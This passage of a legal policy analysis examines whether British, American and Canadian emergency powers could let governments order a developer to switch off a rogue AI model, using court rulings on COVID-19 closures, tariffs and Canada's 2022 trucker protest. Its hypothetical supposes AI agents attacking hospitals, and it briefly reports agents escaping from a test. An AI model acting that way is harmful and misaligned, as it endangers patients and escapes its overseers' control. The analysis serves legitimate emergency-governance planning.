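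Lord Spellar raised a similar concern at the July hearing, asking Hargreaves whether Britain needed something like the Defence of the Realm Act, which gave ministers sweeping powers in the First World War. Hargreaves replied that the mechanics had been in place for a century. He said a readiness bill would prepare the economy beforehand, and if war came Parliament would add wartime powers as an "overlay". So he and Mason both expect a second Act, and differ mainly over how much of it to write in advance. Hargreaves's approach assumes that Parliament will be able to meet and agree once the crisis has begun.

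The cap on prison sentences would matter for AI, but most of the other gaps would not, since switching off a model does not require conscription.

### Would ministers choose differently for AI?

Rees-Mogg's argument could cause trouble for an AI halt, because nobody could call the danger unforeseen. MPs have already debated shutdown powers, and a developer's lawyers could say that the government had ample time to legislate and chose not to. That argument should fail in the live-incident case. Section 21 requires the need for new rules to be urgent, but it doesn't require ministers to have prepared well. The government could also know that AI agents might one day attack hospitals without knowing which model will attack which hospitals tonight. The Lords committee's view that emergency legislation is never an acceptable alternative to planning would embarrass ministers in Parliament, but it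 would not give a judge grounds to quash the order. The developer's argument would become stronger after a week or two, when Parliament could have passed an Act.

Johnson's argument, on the other hand, supports using Part 2 for AI. In 2020 he could point to the 1984 Act, but a minister dealing with AI would have no equivalent law that was familiar and carried lighter scrutiny. The nearest equivalent, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was not yet law in the autumn of 2026.

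The main alternative would be to pass a new Act quickly, and Parliament can move faster than it did in 2020. On Saturday 12 April 2025, it returned from its Easter break and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day. The government feared that the Chinese owner of the Scunthorpe steelworks was about to close its blast furnaces. The Act lets ministers tell a steel company how to use its equipment, take control if it disobeys, and prosecute offenders, who can face up to two years in prison. Much of the Act could serve as a model for an AI shutdown law that covers data centres instead of steelworks.

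Ministers would have good reasons to prefer such an Act. It could last longer than 30 days, carry heavier penalties and apply expressly to companies abroad, and the courts could not strike it down. But even one day may be too long to wait when surgeons are cancelling operations, and officials would have to draft the bill first. Parliament was able to pass the 342-page Coronavirus Act in a week partly because officials had drafted some of it after Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic rehearsal. The government has published no comparable draft for AI, and Sobel's amendment mainly concerns preparation.

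In the live-incident case, ministers would therefore do best to make emergency regulations that night and ask Parliament for an Act within days, much as the Covid Inquiry suggests for pandemics. Their record gives some reason to doubt they would. They would have to declare the first emergency of this kind in half a century, over a technology the government wants to attract, and defend it in both Houses within a week. Many ministers would first call the developer and ask it to stop. If the company kept promising to contain the agents within a few hours, ministers might delay the regulations too long to protect the hospitals.

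Hargreaves told the National Resilience Committee that officials were also studying a gap that arises before any emergency. He said a company can make decisions that make sense for its own business but could cause an emergency for everyone else, and he compared this to pollution, which governments already control through environmental law. He named no industry, but a developer that releases a risky model to keep up with rivals would fit the description. If Parliament created a power over such companies that covered AI, ministers would have the kind of specific law they have preferred for fifty years, and Part 2 would probably stay unused.

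## Could a US governor or president halt AI by declaring an emergency?

In the live-incident case, a governor could probably halt the AI system, but only if the harm reached the governor's own state. A president would find it harder, because declaring a national emergency gives presidents access to powers that Congress has written into other statutes, and none of those powers clearly lets them switch off an American company's AI model.

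The difference between a governor's and a president's emergency powers comes from the US Constitution. States have a general authority to protect health, safety and order, known as the police power, and a state legislature can delegate much of it to the governor during an emergency. The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists, so Congress has no general police power to delegate to the president.

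### California's emergency law

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so its governor could reach more of the leading developers than any other governor. The 1970 *California Emergency Services Act* covers natural, man-made and war-caused emergencies. Under section 8558 of the California Government Code, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when a disaster or "extreme peril" threatens people and property in California. The section's examples include fires, floods, epidemics, riots and cyberterrorism. The legislature added cyberterrorism in 2018 through *Senate Bill No. 532*. *Examples of States that Expressly Include and Define Cyber Incidents* (Greenberg, 2022) also lists Utah and Virginia.

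The governor would not have to show that the live-incident case was "cyberterrorism", which suggests a person with a political motive, when perhaps nobody meant any harm. The list only gives examples, and it ends with "other conditions" too large for a single city or county to control. Agents that have stopped surgery at several Californian hospitals would fit that description whoever launched them.

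Once the governor has proclaimed an emergency, the Act offers several powers that could support a halt order:

- Section 8627 gives the governor "all police power vested in the state" within the affected area, where this is necessary for the purposes of the Act. SCOCAblog's *It's time to amend the Emergency Services Act* identifies this as the key language. It would be the main basis for ordering a developer to withdraw a model.
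- Section 8571 lets the governor suspend regulatory statutes that would hinder the response. For example, if a state privacy rule stopped hospitals from sharing their computer logs with investigators, the governor could lift it for the time being.
- Section 8572 lets the governor commandeer private property, including a data centre, but the state must pay for it.

The governor's orders must be in writing and take effect immediately. They need no vote, whereas the UK Parliament must approve emergency regulations within a week. The emergency has no fixed end date and continues until the governor ends it or both houses of the legislature pass a resolution to end it. California's COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

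Anyone who disobeys commits a misdemeanour, but the penalty is light, at most six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. As in England, a court injunction and orders addressed to named managers would probably work better than this penalty.

### What the courts made of the 2020 closures

The closest precedent for a mass halt order is the closure of businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom closed every California business he considered non-essential, then decided when each kind could reopen and under what rules. This account comes from opponents of the policy, in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Ghost Golf v. Newsom Petition for Review*, but the basic facts are undisputed. Most other governors issued similar orders, and business owners sued in many states.

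| State | What the challengers attacked | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*, April 2020 | The governor's closure of businesses that were not "life-sustaining" | Upheld | The pandemic was a disaster under the state's emergency code, which gives the governor broad powers |
| Wisconsin, *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, May 2020 | A stay-at-home and closure order from the state's top health official | Struck down, 4–3 | The official had skipped the required rule-making process and exceeded her powers under public health law |
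| Michigan, October 2020 | The governor's orders under an emergency law of 1945 | Law struck down, 4–3 | The law handed the legislature's power to the governor, with vague limits and no end date |
| California, *Newsom v. Superior Court*, 2021 | An order changing how the November 2020 election would run | Upheld | The governor may make orders with the force of legislation in an emergency |

The Pennsylvania case is the most helpful for an AI halt. The challengers pointed out that nobody had found the virus on their premises. The court replied that the disaster covered the whole state, so the governor did not have to show that each business was a source of infection. A governor facing an attack by rogue AI agents could use similar reasoning against a data centre that was running the same model but had not yet taken part.

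The Wisconsin ruling is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the court said that the case did not concern the governor's own emergency powers. Andrea Palm, who signed the order, ran the state's health department and relied on public health law. An order halting AI would likewise be easier to challenge in court if it came from a state technology agency than if the governor signed it, even if the wording were identical.

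Michigan's ruling is more worrying, because the law it struck down resembled California's. Both gave the governor very broad powers and neither set an end date. But the California Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Newsom v. Superior Court*, finding no unconstitutional transfer of legislative power. A trial judge had barred Newsom from making orders that changed the law, and three appeal judges unanimously overturned that decision, as KQED reported at the time. The state's Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court won't hear challenge to Governor's emergency powers* (2021).

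In a later case, *Ghost Golf, Inc. v. Newsom*, a miniature golf business in Fresno challenged the rules that had kept it shut. A different district of the Court of Appeal followed the 2021 ruling. According to Justia's summary, it held in 2024 that the governor could amend or make laws in an emergency, relying partly on safeguards in the Act, such as the legislature's power to end the emergency at any time. Two appeal courts have now accepted a broad reading of section 8627, but the state's Supreme Court has never ruled directly on how far the section goes.

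### New limits on governors

Legislatures and voters in several states responded to the pandemic by cutting their governors' powers. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky's legislature limited many emergency orders to 30 days, and Ohio's set a 90-day limit. Michigan's legislature repealed the 1945 law, which left the governor with a newer statute that limits an emergency to 28 days unless the legislature consents to a longer one. California did not adopt a fixed time limit.

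None of these limits would stop a governor from halting a model on the first night of an attack on hospitals. They would start to matter if the developer fixed the immediate problem and the governor wanted to keep the model off while investigators checked the fix. In Pennsylvania, a halt could not last more than three weeks unless both chambers of the legislature voted to extend it.

Frazier (2024), in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, argues that lawyers who plan for an AI emergency should pay more attention to legislatures, because COVID-19 weakened both the legal basis and the public support for sweeping action by governors, and in many states power shifted to the legislature. Frazier also points to a little-known source of power, the "continuity of government" clauses in 35 state constitutions. These are based on a model the federal government drafted during the Cold War so that states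 could keep functioning after a catastrophe. Legislatures have rarely used the clauses, so no court has settled what triggers them or what they allow.

The clauses would probably add little to a halt order. They deal mainly with replacing dead or missing officials and keeping public offices open, and many of them refer to enemy attack. But Frazier's broader argument about legislatures is convincing. Many state legislatures are part-time, which is a practical weakness. The Texas legislature, for instance, normally meets for 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call it back in between.

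### Would the same reasoning cover an AI company?

The 2020 closures show that a governor can order thousands of lawful businesses to close within days, under a statute that does not mention them. An AI halt might bind only one developer, but it would differ enough from the closures that a court could not simply apply the pandemic rulings.

Health officials could count infections, hospital beds and deaths, and California tied its later reopening rules to such figures. AI incidents have no equivalent measure. This is a modest problem in the live-incident case, because a judge can count the cancelled operations. The governor would still need evidence that a particular model was responsible, and that evidence might come mostly from the developer.

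Closing a whole sector also protected governors from the charge that they were punishing someone. An order against one company would invite that charge, because the developer would ask why its rivals' models, which might be equally capable of the attack, could stay online. The governor's best answer would be that investigators had traced these agents to this developer's model. That is a more specific justification than golf course owners were given in 2020, so singling out one company might help the state in court if the evidence were good.

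Geography causes more trouble, because California's Act requires peril within California. Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from the UK example, is based in San Francisco, and the agents have attacked hospitals only in Texas. California's governor might not be able to declare an emergency. The governor of Texas could declare one, but the developer is outside the state. The failing card payments might count as peril in California, since they affect Californians too, although they are weaker evidence of "extreme peril" than a closed operating theatre. The Texan governor could still order hospitals and network companies in Texas to block connections to Larch, and order data centres there to stop running it.

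If California's governor did act, the order would also cut off customers in every other state. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long held that this also bars a state from placing an excessive burden on that trade. An AI developer with customers in all fifty states could challenge the order on that ground. But in 2023 the US Supreme Court refused to strike down California's rules on pork merely because they changed how businesses operated in other states. A judge would probably tolerate a nationwide interruption of a few days if Californian patients might otherwise die. An order that stopped the developer only from serving Californian users would be safer in court, but it would do little against agents that can send their requests through a server in another state.

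The White House might also side with the developer. In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the Trump administration asks Congress to override state AI laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. A president cannot cancel a governor's order by proclamation, because only valid federal law overrides state law. But under an executive order of December 2025, federal agencies must identify money they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and the Justice Department could sue. A governor would have to weigh these risks within hours, while also dealing with the hospitals.

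### New York's halt on data-centre permits

New York has shown a less drastic way for a governor to restrain AI. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium on new data centres, which Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) linked to a growing backlash against the industry. The order stops the state's environmental department from processing certain permit applications to build or expand data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. By May, projects waiting to connect to the state's grid had requested almost 12 gigawatts, more than 8 of which were added to the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

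Hochul seems to have relied on a governor's ordinary authority over state agencies. DLA Piper describes the order as an administrative action, and none of the law firms that explained it to their clients mentions a declared emergency. If so, the order is a poor precedent for using emergency law, though it helps show how much a governor can do without such law. The department can delay a discretionary permit without special powers because it could already refuse one.

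The same feature makes the order narrow. It does not apply to applications that the department had accepted as complete before 14 July, or to approvals from towns and counties. Permits that the state has already issued remain valid, as Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) notes. Data centres used mainly for research, education or medical care are exempt, including the state's own Empire AI project. The order would be useless in the live-incident case, because the agents are running on existing computers and the order does not require any of those to stop.

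According to Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, the pause ends when another state agency delivers an environmental study, although most news reports said it would last one year. The order gives that agency 12 months, but if the study is late, the pause continues. In June, New York's legislature had passed its own bill, which combined a fixed one-year moratorium with energy and labour rules, and Hochul had not signed it. Thompson Hine expects developers to challenge the scope of her authority. Developers could argue that a governor should not impose by order what the legislature has put in a bill still awaiting her signature.

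A governor who restricts data centres rather than AI models may also meet less federal resistance. The Regulatory Review reports that the December 2025 order would exempt state data-centre laws from the federal statute that the administration wants. But the exemption does not clearly extend to the threat to withhold funding, so even a governor who acted only through data-centre permits would be taking some risk.

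### What a national emergency unlocks

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 contains no general power to prohibit anything. A president who declares an emergency under it must name other statutes, and gets only the powers in those statutes. More than a hundred provisions become available this way, including ones on military construction and the call-up of reserve troops. Declaring rogue AI agents a national emergency would therefore have almost no effect by itself. The president's lawyers would have to find another statute that authorizes halting AI.

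A president would probably start with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which presidents mostly use for sanctions. It gives them extensive economic powers once they declare an emergency (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A president would have to overcome several obstacles to use it against an AI system.

The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. If a foreign group had launched the agents, the foreign source would be easy to show. If an American customer had launched them, or they had escaped from a test in San Francisco, the government would have to base its case on the foreign servers that some of them were using. A judge might see those servers as an accident of how the internet works rather than the source of the threat.

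The order must also concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Large AI developers have foreign customers and often foreign investors, so government lawyers could argue that nearly everything a developer owns qualifies. The phrase "any interest" is broad enough to make that argument plausible. But that reading would turn a law about foreign threats into a power over most large American companies, and judges have recently become less willing to read IEEPA that broadly.

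In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the US Supreme Court held on 20 February, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president impose tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then set duties that reached 145% on most Chinese goods. The government argued that the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute gave him this power. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that when Congress delegates that power, it does so explicitly and with limits.

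A halt order would avoid the central problem in that case, which was that IEEPA does not mention taxes. The Act does let a president "prevent or prohibit" the use of property and transactions in it, and an order to stop running a model is a prohibition in the ordinary sense. The Court itself contrasted tariffs with blocking imports or dealings, which presidents have often done under the Act.

Other parts of the ruling are less favourable. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also applied the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects clear words from Congress before it reads a vague statute as granting a power of great economic and political importance. The three justices rejected the government's argument that emergency laws should be exempt because they exist to deal with what nobody foresaw. They also counted the lack of precedent against the tariffs, since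 no president had used IEEPA to impose them in almost fifty years.

Only three of the nine justices signed that part of the opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary, so it is uncertain how a majority would treat a different emergency order. The size of the order would probably matter even to the three. Switching off one model for a week to protect hospitals is a much smaller claim of power than taxing imports from every country. An order that stopped all advanced AI training in the United States would more closely resemble the tariffs, and a developer could argue that no president had ever claimed such a power under the Act.

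Congress has also barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", a rule known as the Berman Amendment. In 2020, Trump tried to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA, and two federal judges blocked the attempt partly for this reason. A chatbot's answers are arguably informational materials too. The government could reply that it was stopping an attack, not suppressing speech. That argument would be persuasive in the live-incident case, but less so if the model's users were mostly asking it ordinary questions.

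An older statute, the Communications Act of 1934, lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" under section 706, but only during a war or a threat of war. A national emergency alone is enough only for radio. A threat from AI agents acting for no foreign state would not meet the condition for wires. A data centre is also not obviously a communication facility, since its main business may be computing rather than carrying messages.

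### Could a president act without a statute?

If no statute fits, a president might claim that the Constitution itself allows him to protect the country. The leading case against this is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the mills so that weapons production could continue. Truman had no statute to rely on and argued that the emergency justified the order. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3, less than two months after the seizure.

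Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion provides the standard test for such claims. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. When Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain and may depend on events. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

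It is debatable whether a president who halted AI would be in the same position as Truman. In 1947 Congress voted down the seizure power and enacted a different procedure for strikes. A developer would compare that to Congress considering shutdown bills and passing none, but the two are not very close, because a stalled bill shows only that Congress has not decided. A president would more plausibly be acting amid congressional silence, where urgency carries some legal weight. Truman also had an alternative, since Congress had given him a way to delay the strike. With patients at risk and no other statute available, a president would have a better case than Truman did, at least for a few days.

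Such an order would still be legally risky. Jackson warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and Roberts quoted the phrase in the tariff case. A developer could ask a federal court to block the order on the day it was issued, as the steel companies did. A president who expected to lose in court might prefer a weaker power that a statute clearly grants.

### The power behind the Fable 5 order

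That may help explain why the Commerce Department used export-control law rather than emergency powers in June 2026, when it made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg published the department's letter four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the legal basis. The letter, known as an "is informed" notice, cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports for military intelligence purposes.

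The 2018 Act is a permanent law, so nobody had to declare an emergency. After an older export statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the export rules in force until 2018 by renewing a national emergency under IEEPA every year. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 in 2015, the same letter would have depended on an emergency declaration.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal theory plausible but doubted that it justified the order's full scope. Sending a model's weights abroad is clearly an export of technology. Under a long-standing rule, so is giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights. The export rules have traditionally treated remote access to software as a service outside their scope. In January the House of Representatives passed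 a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

The Harvard essay also points out that the military intelligence regulation concerns users in listed countries such as Russia and China, whereas the letter covered every foreign national, including a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. The letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The government's best reply is that a rival with access could copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Access would then start to look like a transfer of technology. But the essay notes that the export rules do not treat finished software as a release of its source code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the software.

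The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the controls were lifted a week later, while S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal partial. Either way, judges may never decide whether the order was lawful. That is part of the appeal for a government in a hurry, because a legally doubtful order that lasts 18 days may achieve its purpose before any court can rule on it.

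The department could also act without much resistance from the rest of the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other department had to approve the letter, S&P Global reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through that review. He added that AI companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate with the government's voluntary testing scheme. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters rather than rules that apply to everyone.

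In the live-incident case, a similar letter would probably be the federal government's fastest option, but it would be less reliable the second time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals in case such controls return. If the developer had done so, the agents could keep running on any American account they could use. The letter might also slow the repair. Rozenshtein warns that controls on a model's weights could lock out the foreign researchers who know how to fix it.

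A governor's order could fill part of that gap. If Californian hospitals were among the victims, the governor could order the developer to stop serving American users, while a Commerce Department order covered foreign ones. The two orders would rest on different laws, so a judge who blocked one would not automatically lift the other. But the governor and the president would have to agree on the same night that the model should be off, and in 2026 they disagreed about whether states should regulate AI at all.

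## What does Canada's 2022 emergency show?

In February 2022, Canada's federal government declared an emergency to end a protest led by truck drivers. This was the first use of the 1988 Emergencies Act, and two courts have since ruled the declaration unlawful. No British court has ruled on Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, so the Canadian judgments are a useful guide to how a court might examine a halt order. They suggest that Canada's cabinet could declare an emergency in the live-incident case if it had better evidence than in 2022. The orders it could then make would depend heavily on whether somebody had meant to cause the attack.

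### The four types of emergency

Under the War Measures Act, a cabinet proclamation was conclusive proof of war, invasion or insurrection, so courts could not question it. This was true even when the government used the law in peacetime in 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Parliament replaced the law with the Emergencies Act in 1988 to prevent a repeat.

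Section 3 of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that either seriously endangers the lives, health or safety of Canadians and exceeds the capacity or authority of a province, or seriously threatens the government's ability to preserve Canada's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. In both cases, the situation must also be one that "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada". This last-resort test is stricter than the British one, which ministers can meet if existing law might not be effective enough.

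The situation must also fit one of four types, each with its own powers.

| Type | Cause | Time limit | Power closest to a halt order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution | 90 days | Requisition property |
| Public order | Threats to the security of Canada | 30 days | Prohibit the use of specified property |
| International | Intimidation, coercion or serious force involving Canada and another country | 60 days | Control a specified industry or service |
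| War | Armed conflict involving Canada or an ally | 120 days | Almost anything necessary or advisable, except conscription |

Cabinet can renew an emergency more than once, each time for up to the original period. The government must ask both Houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration and every renewal, and either House can end the emergency by voting no. Twenty MPs or ten senators can also force a vote on ending it early. The government must set up an inquiry within 60 days after the emergency ends.

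### Could the public welfare powers stop a model?

A public welfare emergency covers disasters, so it is the natural place to look for a power to deal with a runaway AI system. Section 8 limits cabinet to a closed list of powers. Cabinet can restrict travel, evacuate people, requisition property, direct people to provide essential services, and regulate the distribution of essential goods and services. It can also make emergency payments, set up shelters and hospitals, repair damage, clean up the environment and punish disobedience.

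Nothing on the list lets cabinet prohibit an activity in general, and there is no catch-all item at the end. British ministers have more freedom, because the powers listed in section 22 of their Act are only examples. A Canadian drafter would have to build a halt order from items meant for other purposes:

- **Requisitioning property.** Officials could take over the machines running the model in a Canadian data centre and switch them off. This is the strongest basis for a halt, but it would not stop the developer from moving the model to machines that the order did not cover.
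- **Directing people to provide essential services.** Cabinet could tell a data centre's engineers to disconnect the machines, in return for reasonable pay. Switching something off is an odd example of providing a service, so the order would do better to describe the work as restoring the hospitals' networks.
- **Regulating essential goods, services and resources.** If computing power is an essential resource, cabinet might reserve it for hospitals and deny it to the model. The developer could reply that this item is for rationing things like fuel, and that its chatbot is not essential to anyone.

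Cabinet could therefore probably switch off particular machines, but it would struggle to make the developer withdraw the model from every user in Canada. It could stop a training run by taking over the computers, if this was necessary to deal with the emergency.

The penalties are a better deterrent than the British ones, at least for managers. Disobeying an order carries up to five years in prison, compared with three months in the UK, although the maximum fine is only $5,000. The Act also bars lawsuits against people for what they do in good faith while providing services under an order.

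### Nine days in February 2022

The protest began over a rule that truck drivers entering Canada had to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The "Freedom Convoy" reached Ottawa on 28 January with hundreds of vehicles and blocked the city centre for about three weeks. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit, which carries 30% of Canada's road trade with the United States, according to the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026).

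According to the Federal Court of Appeal's judgment (2026), police cleared the bridge on 13 February. On 14 February, police at a blockade in Coutts, Alberta, seized 14 firearms and arrested eleven people, four of whom faced charges of conspiracy to commit murder. The government declared a public order emergency the same day.

On 15 February, cabinet made two sets of rules. The first banned people from joining, travelling to or supplying any public assembly likely to lead to a breach of the peace, and let officials require tow-truck operators to remove vehicles. The second required banks, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to freeze the accounts of anyone involved and report what they held to the police or the intelligence service. Financial institutions froze about 257 accounts. Between 17 and 21 February, police in Ottawa arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles.

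The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February, when the police had nearly finished. The motion reached the Senate on 22 February, and the government ended the emergency the next day, before senators had voted. Parliament's approval therefore had little influence on what happened in the streets. A week-long AI halt might end before either House voted on it.

### Why the inquiry and the courts disagreed

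Justice Paul Rouleau led the mandatory inquiry, which heard 76 witnesses, including the prime minister. In February 2023 he concluded that the government had met "the very high threshold" for using the Act. But he observed that words such as "threat" and "serious" leave room for reasonable people to disagree.

In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unlawful. Three appeal judges unanimously agreed in January 2026. Both courts found that the government had not justified its claims that there was a threat to security and that the available alternatives were inadequate, and that it had violated protesters' rights.

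For a public order emergency, the Act uses the definition of a security threat in the law governing CSIS, Canada's intelligence service. The government relied on the part of the definition that covers "serious violence" against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose. The judges held that violence against people had to involve at least bodily harm. Mosley accepted that wrecking infrastructure could be serious violence against property, for example if this cut off the energy people needed to heat their homes. But the Federal Court of Appeal refused to count merely making infrastructure unusable, because then the definition could cover any protest that blocked a railway or pipeline. Apart from the weapons at Coutts, the appeal court found very little hard evidence of serious violence or threats of it.

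The existence of other options damaged the government's case just as much. The police could already arrest people for blocking highways, and an Ontario court had granted injunctions. Mosley saw no obstacle to bringing in officers from other forces, and he did not see why provinces could not have compelled tow-truck drivers to help. The appeal judges thought the main problem in Ottawa was a shortage of police, which new prohibitions would not solve. Most provinces had also told the federal government they could cope. Only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland appear to have supported the declaration.

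The assembly ban applied across the country and covered even people who only stood outside Parliament with a placard. The courts held that this breached freedom of expression under the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights. They also held that requiring banks to pass on customers' financial information without a warrant was an unreasonable search. The appeal court did not apply this second finding to the freezing of accounts.

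Rouleau was investigating what had happened, while the judges were ruling on whether it was legal. The judges also gave cabinet less room to interpret the Act. In 1988, Parliament changed the bill so that cabinet needed "reasonable grounds" to declare an emergency, instead of merely being "of the opinion" that one existed. The minister responsible said at the time that this would let people challenge a declaration in court. In other emergencies, judges have often been less willing to intervene. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) describes "reflexive deference" as the norm when common-law courts review declared emergencies.

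The government says the courts judged it with hindsight, deciding for themselves whether there was an emergency instead of asking whether cabinet acted reasonably on what it knew. A lawyer interviewed in National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach* made a similar point, adding that it is hard to question a prediction after the feared events did not happen. Mosley gave the government some support by writing that he might have agreed to use the Act had he been in cabinet.

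The complaint is partly fair. For example, the appeal judges cited a police report that seems to date from a few hours after the declaration. But much of their reasoning rests on what the government knew or could have found out on 14 February, such as the provinces' objections and CSIS's view that the protests were not a security threat. The judges accepted that cabinet did not have to wait for violence or follow CSIS's assessment, but objected that it had too little evidence of its own.

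The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal, according to its case page, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The government's written argument is due by 1 February 2027. A ruling for the government could make the Act considerably easier to use, but for now the appeal court's strict reading stands.

### Which type of emergency would an AI incident be?

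In the live-incident case, the answer depends on why the agents attacked. If they escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, cabinet could call the attack an accident and declare a public welfare emergency. The Act does not define "accident", but the ordinary meaning covers a machine that causes harm nobody intended. The other conditions for this type of emergency include danger to life and a breakdown in essential services, and cancelled operations could be evidence of both.

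If a criminal had sent the agents, the event would not count as an "accident", and cabinet would have to use the public order type of emergency. The serious-violence part of that definition would be a poor basis, because the criminal might want only money, and locking a hospital out of its computers might not count as violence. But the definition also covers sabotage that harms Canada's interests. The government did not rely on sabotage in 2022, so the courts have not ruled on what it includes. If a judge accepted sabotage as the basis, cabinet would gain the power to prohibit the use of "specified property". That could cover every computer in Canada running the model, which is much closer to a halt order than anything in section 8.

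A hostile government's attack might justify declaring an international emergency, which would let cabinet control a whole industry, including its equipment, but cabinet cannot use those powers to suppress or control the communication of information. A developer would probably argue that this limit protects its chatbot's answers.

At first, investigators may not know whether anybody directed the agents. The Act does not forbid cabinet from declaring two types of emergency at once, but cabinet would need reasonable grounds for each. If it chose the wrong type, its order might have no legal basis.

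The provinces could cause further delay. Before declaring a public welfare emergency, cabinet must consult every province where the direct effects occur, with no exception for urgency. If the effects occur mainly in one province, its government must first say that it cannot cope. If the agents had hit nine hospitals in Ontario and one in Quebec, Ontario's government could have blocked the declaration by insisting that it had the attack under control. For a public order emergency affecting several provinces, cabinet can consult some of them after the declaration if waiting would undermine the response.

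### Would ordinary law be enough?

A federal cabinet would have a better answer to this question in the live-incident case than it had in 2022. Ottawa's police had the legal power to clear the streets but not enough officers. In the live-incident case, the developer could cut off the agents by withdrawing the model but refuses to, and the government lacks the legal power to compel it. A declaration would be harder to defend if the developer were cooperating and nobody knew how to remove the agents, because an order to stop would not give anyone that knowledge.

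Cabinet would still have to address the obvious alternatives. A hospital or a provincial government might get an injunction against the developer within hours, and disobeying a court order is already a crime. Provinces also have their own emergency laws. If Quebec could order a data centre in Montreal to disconnect the model, the developer would argue that a federal emergency was unnecessary.

The government argued in 2022 that the protests exceeded provincial capacity because they crossed provincial borders. The appeal court rejected that argument, since it would turn almost any problem affecting two provinces into a national emergency. The court also distinguished a province that cannot act from one that chooses not to. If Quebec could switch off the Montreal data centre but decided to keep it running, cabinet could not rely on the danger to patients to overrule the province. Cabinet would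 have to show a serious threat to Canada's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity, which is much harder when the danger is to ten hospitals.

The judges said that the last-resort test should not be a "straitjacket", and they did not expect cabinet to check every statute in the middle of a crisis. But ministers had left no explanation of why they thought the existing criminal law was too weak, and the court would not let government lawyers supply one later.

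### What cabinet would need on record

The 2022 documents show how incomplete the record can be when a government acts in a hurry. The Clerk of the Privy Council, the country's most senior civil servant, advised the prime minister that the protests met the legal definition of a security threat, but warned that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge". In the same memo, the Clerk promised a more detailed threat assessment, which never arrived. On the day of the declaration, the head of the national police force wrote to the public safety minister's office that the police had not exhausted their existing powers. She later testified that she had been unable to present this view at a meeting of the ministers' crisis group the day before.

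To avoid the same result, a cabinet ordering an AI halt would need to have at least the following before it declared an emergency:

- a written assessment from the government's own cyber security experts, identifying the model and explaining how they know the agents depend on it;
- figures from hospitals on cancelled operations and patients at risk, since the 2022 record contained no evidence that anyone's health was seriously in danger;
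- a short account of the other laws that officials considered and why each would be too slow or too weak;
- the provinces' views, with a reply to any that objected;
- an explanation of how switching off the model would help.

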